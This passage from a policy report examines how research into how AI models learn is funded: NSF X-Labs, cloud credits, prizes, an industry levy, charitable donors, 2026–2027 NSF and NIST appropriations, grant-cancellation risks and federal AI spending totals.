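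The US government now wants more organisations like this. The NSF is investing $1.5 billion over the next decade in X-Labs, independent teams of researchers, engineers and entrepreneurs that get paid as they reach agreed milestones. The three topics it announced in September 2026 are AI for physical systems, predicting what biological sequences do, and computing at the limits of physics, none of which is about how generative models learn.

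An X-Lab could be a good way to study how abilities and risks change together as models improve, which no public programme covers. The team would have to train families of models every year, keep the checkpoints, and repeat the same tests for long enough to see a trend. Ten staff at an assumed $250,000 each, including overheads, would cost $2.5 million a year. Training the family of 45 models four times would add about $0.8 million, and training one model of Chinchilla's size about $1.2 million. The total of $4.5 million a year, or $22 million over five years, is about 1.5% of the X-Labs budget. Milestones would work better if they specified which models and data the team had to publish, rather than findings, which nobody knows in advance.

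Computing credits suit this research badly. When the National AI Research Resource pilot began, Microsoft offered $20 million in cloud credits, and OpenAI offered up to $1 million in access to its models for research on safety and AI's effects on society. Cloud credits can pay for training small models. Credits for a company's own models usually only let researchers send prompts and read answers, which is enough for evaluations but not for interpretability research. A company can also withdraw a model while a researcher is still studying it.

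The Inverse Scaling Prize of 2022 offered a top prize of $100,000 for an important task on which larger models reliably did worse. The organisers never awarded it, but they gave 11 smaller prizes for the tasks that *Inverse Scaling Can Become U-Shaped* later reexamined. The contest turned up examples that one laboratory might not have thought of, but it was less good at explaining them, because a judge can measure a drop in score much more easily than check an explanation. A prize would therefore suit a problem whose answers the organisers already know, like the backdoor tests in TrojAI.

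No government appears to charge AI developers a levy to fund research, but the United Kingdom charges gambling companies one. Since April 2025, they have had to pay between 0.1% and 1.1% of what they keep from customers' bets. The government expected the levy to raise about £100 million a year and reserved a fifth of it for research, which a public funding body manages. Companies previously contributed voluntarily, so critics could say that the companies influenced what researchers studied.

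Even a small levy on AI companies' revenue would raise a lot by the standards of this field. SemiAnalysis put Anthropic's annualised revenue at over $25 billion in the spring of 2026, and 0.1% of that is over $25 million, more than the $20 million for the NSF's whole programme on safe learning. A levy would raise more as the industry grew, but the money could disappear after a crash, when companies would also be cutting their own research. A government that relied on the levy to run its laboratories might also hesitate to restrict the companies paying it.

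### Charitable funders

Charities can commit money for several years without waiting for a legislature. Schmidt Sciences, which former Google head Eric Schmidt founded with his wife Wendy, supports researchers at universities and non-profits. In *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI*, Schmidt Sciences says the field needs sustained support for ambitious projects that take time, computing power and several kinds of expertise. It also wants methods that stay useful as the technology changes.

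Several of its projects are close to the science of learning. One tests how well models combine skills, which may set an upper limit on the risks they pose. If a harm requires combining skills in a way a model can't manage, evaluators would have reason to rule it out without testing for it specifically. The evidence that reinforcement learning can teach new combinations makes such a limit harder to establish. Another project extends scaling laws to pretraining changes meant to make models safer, which would help developers predict whether a change that works on a small model will still work on a large one.

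But a charity depends on its donors. The FTX Future Fund, which supported research on risks from AI, collapsed in November 2022 along with the cryptocurrency exchange whose founders financed it. Some researchers never received grants they had been promised, and others faced demands to return money. Even a charity with secure finances can change its priorities, and the public has no say in them. Charities are therefore better placed to start a field of research than to guarantee its long-term funding. If a field depends on two or three charities, its researchers are also likely to study the questions those charities find interesting.

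### What has Congress done with the proposed cuts?

The president's budget is only a request, and Congress has so far rejected the largest cuts. For fiscal 2026, which began in October 2025, the White House asked for a 57% cut to the NSF. Lawmakers agreed on about $8.8 billion, down from $9.1 billion the year before, according to FedScoop's *House, Senate lawmakers ignore requested Trump cuts at key science agencies*.

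The White House again proposed cutting NSF's budget for fiscal 2027, in a request dated 3 April (NSF, *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress*, 2026). By the end of April, a House subcommittee had approved a smaller cut. *House panel reins in Trump’s proposed cuts to science funding* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) gives the figures for the request and the House bill. The Senate figures in the table come from the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, a summary of a draft bill that the committee released in November.

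| | Fiscal 2026 | Request for 2027 | House bill | Senate draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSF | $8.75 billion | about $4 billion | $7 billion | $8.8 billion |
| NIST | $1.85 billion | $0.85 billion | $1.3 billion | $1.1 billion |

The House bill would cut NIST's funding by about 30%, or about 14% excluding local projects requested by individual members of Congress. Those projects account for $662 million of this year's $1.85 billion and $275 million of the House bill.

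Neither chamber's bill is final. Lieberman (2026), in *Averting a Shutdown, Congress Punts Federal Spending Decisions to December*, reports that on 1 September the House approved a stopgap that keeps spending at 2026 levels until 11 December. McKenzie (2026), in *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed*, described the Senate's plans for the NSF as a modest increase, whereas the House proposed a 20% cut. In mid-November, *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*, from the advocacy group Stand Up for Science Foundation, called both the sums and the rules protecting them unsettled. Lieberman notes that in recent years Congress hasn't finished its budget until February or March. Programme managers who don't know their budget until the fiscal year is nearly half over will find it hard to launch anything new.

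Even when Congress rejects a cut, the NSF's budget may not grow. Widder (2026), in *Hard Times at the National Science Foundation*, calculates that the agency's 2026 budget is almost the same as its 2006 budget after inflation. Widder has spent a career arguing for the agency, but the figures come from official budget tables. Four times in twenty years, Congress passed laws that authorised doubling the NSF's budget, but it never appropriated the money. One of those laws was the CHIPS and Science Act, which the 2023 research plan cited as a source of funds.

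The request would cut funding for new grants by a larger share than the NSF's overall budget, because the NSF would still have to pay for grants it has already made. Widder says the share of applications that succeed would fall from 19% to 7%. On average, a researcher would need about 14 applications to win one grant, up from about five now. If each application takes a month to write, winning a three-year grant would take over a year of work. The request would also cut the budget of the NSF's technology directorate, which helps run AI Forge, by 43%.

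### Can a grant survive a change of mind?

Researchers can also lose money that Congress has approved. The White House budget office has proposed rules that would give political appointees more say over grants and let agencies end them "for convenience", according to *OMB Reaches For Congress’s Purse Strings But December Is Coming*, an analysis by the law firm Akin. The stopgap blocks these rules until it expires.

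Another method is the pocket rescission. When a president asks Congress to cancel some spending, the government may withhold the money for up to 45 days while Congress considers the request. If the president asks less than 45 days before the money expires, the money can expire during that period, even if Congress does nothing. On 25 September 2026, five days before the fiscal year ended, the White House asked to cancel $810 million across several departments, including the Commerce Department, which includes NIST, though most of the money was for other purposes.

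Uncertain funding does the most harm to long projects. If a project has a 10% chance of losing its funding each year, a one-year project has a 90% chance of finishing, but a five-year project has only a 59% chance. A sensible researcher will therefore choose short projects, so the threat of cuts can discourage fundamental research even if the cuts never happen.

One remedy is to pay for the whole project at the start, but an agency that switches to this can start fewer projects at first. Suppose an agency has $100 million a year and supports 100 projects at $1 million a year each for five years, with 20 starting every year. If it begins to pay new projects in full, it still owes $80 million to the old ones in the first year. The remaining $20 million pays for four new projects instead of 20. The number rises to 8, 12, 16 and then 20 in the following years, so the agency starts 60 projects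 over five years instead of 100. After that it can start 20 a year as before, each fully funded from the start. Paying in full also doesn't help much if the agency can end the grant and demand back whatever the team hasn't spent.

### The science report of July 2026

The administration's science policy includes some of the remedies. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the director of OSTP, published *Science: A New Golden Age* with a memo on research priorities for the fiscal 2028 budget. According to Edwards (2026), in *White House OSTP Report Offers Recommendations to Revitalize R&D Enterprise*, the memo calls for agencies to shift money towards foundational research, the physical sciences and engineering, and to try longer grants, fast grants for exploratory work, and prizes. Agencies with research budgets of at least $3 billion had 90 days to explain how they would do this. The White House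 has since described its August strategy for military and homeland technology as consistent with the memo.

Longer grants would be well suited to studying how models learn. But the report's plans for AI are mostly about using it in science, including scientific datasets, automated laboratories and the Genesis Mission. None of these plans requires funding research into why models behave as they do.

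Two other changes could hinder that research. Trisha Ray writes in the Atlantic Council's assessment that the documents reduce the overheads universities can charge and require universities to share project costs with private funders or state and local governments. A university that needs a company to pay part of the cost will struggle most to fund questions that companies have little reason to study, unless a charity contributes.

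Tess deBlanc-Knowles, a former OSTP adviser, credits the administration with backing good ideas about longer grants and investment in people, but argues that experiments with funding can't make up for a shrinking budget. She seems right, because an agency that doubles the length of its grants without more money can fund only half as many new ones each year, and only a quarter as many if its budget also halves.

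### How much do governments spend compared with companies?

The Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that Eric Schmidt founded, put US federal spending on AI research at roughly $3 billion a year (SCSP, 2024). It compared this with a target of $32 billion from the National Security Commission on AI, which Schmidt had chaired. The commission chose a sum similar to what the government spends on biomedical research, so the target reflected ambition more than an estimate of what the work would cost.

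Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 alone cost about a sixth of that $3 billion, and nearly 25 times as much as all of Safe Learning-Enabled Systems. But xAI was paying for a product, and could have spent the same amount while learning very little about why Grok 4 works. The cost of particular experiments is a more useful guide to whether public research is too small, and many important experiments cost less than $1 million.

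Federal totals are unreliable, SCSP explains, because agencies don't report AI spending in a standard or timely way, stopgap budgets make it hard to see what each programme received, and spending is spread across over 200 programmes. Agencies also count research that uses AI together with research about AI, as the NSF does in its figure of over $700 million a year.

Funding announcements also make it hard to judge how much is spent on this research. X-Labs, the Allen Institute's project and the regional hubs add up to about $1.75 billion, but most of that is spread over a decade, $77 million of it comes from Nvidia, and very little will fund research into how generative models learn. Agencies could make the figures much more useful by recording, for each grant, the amount paid each year and whether AI is the subject of the research or a tool used in it.
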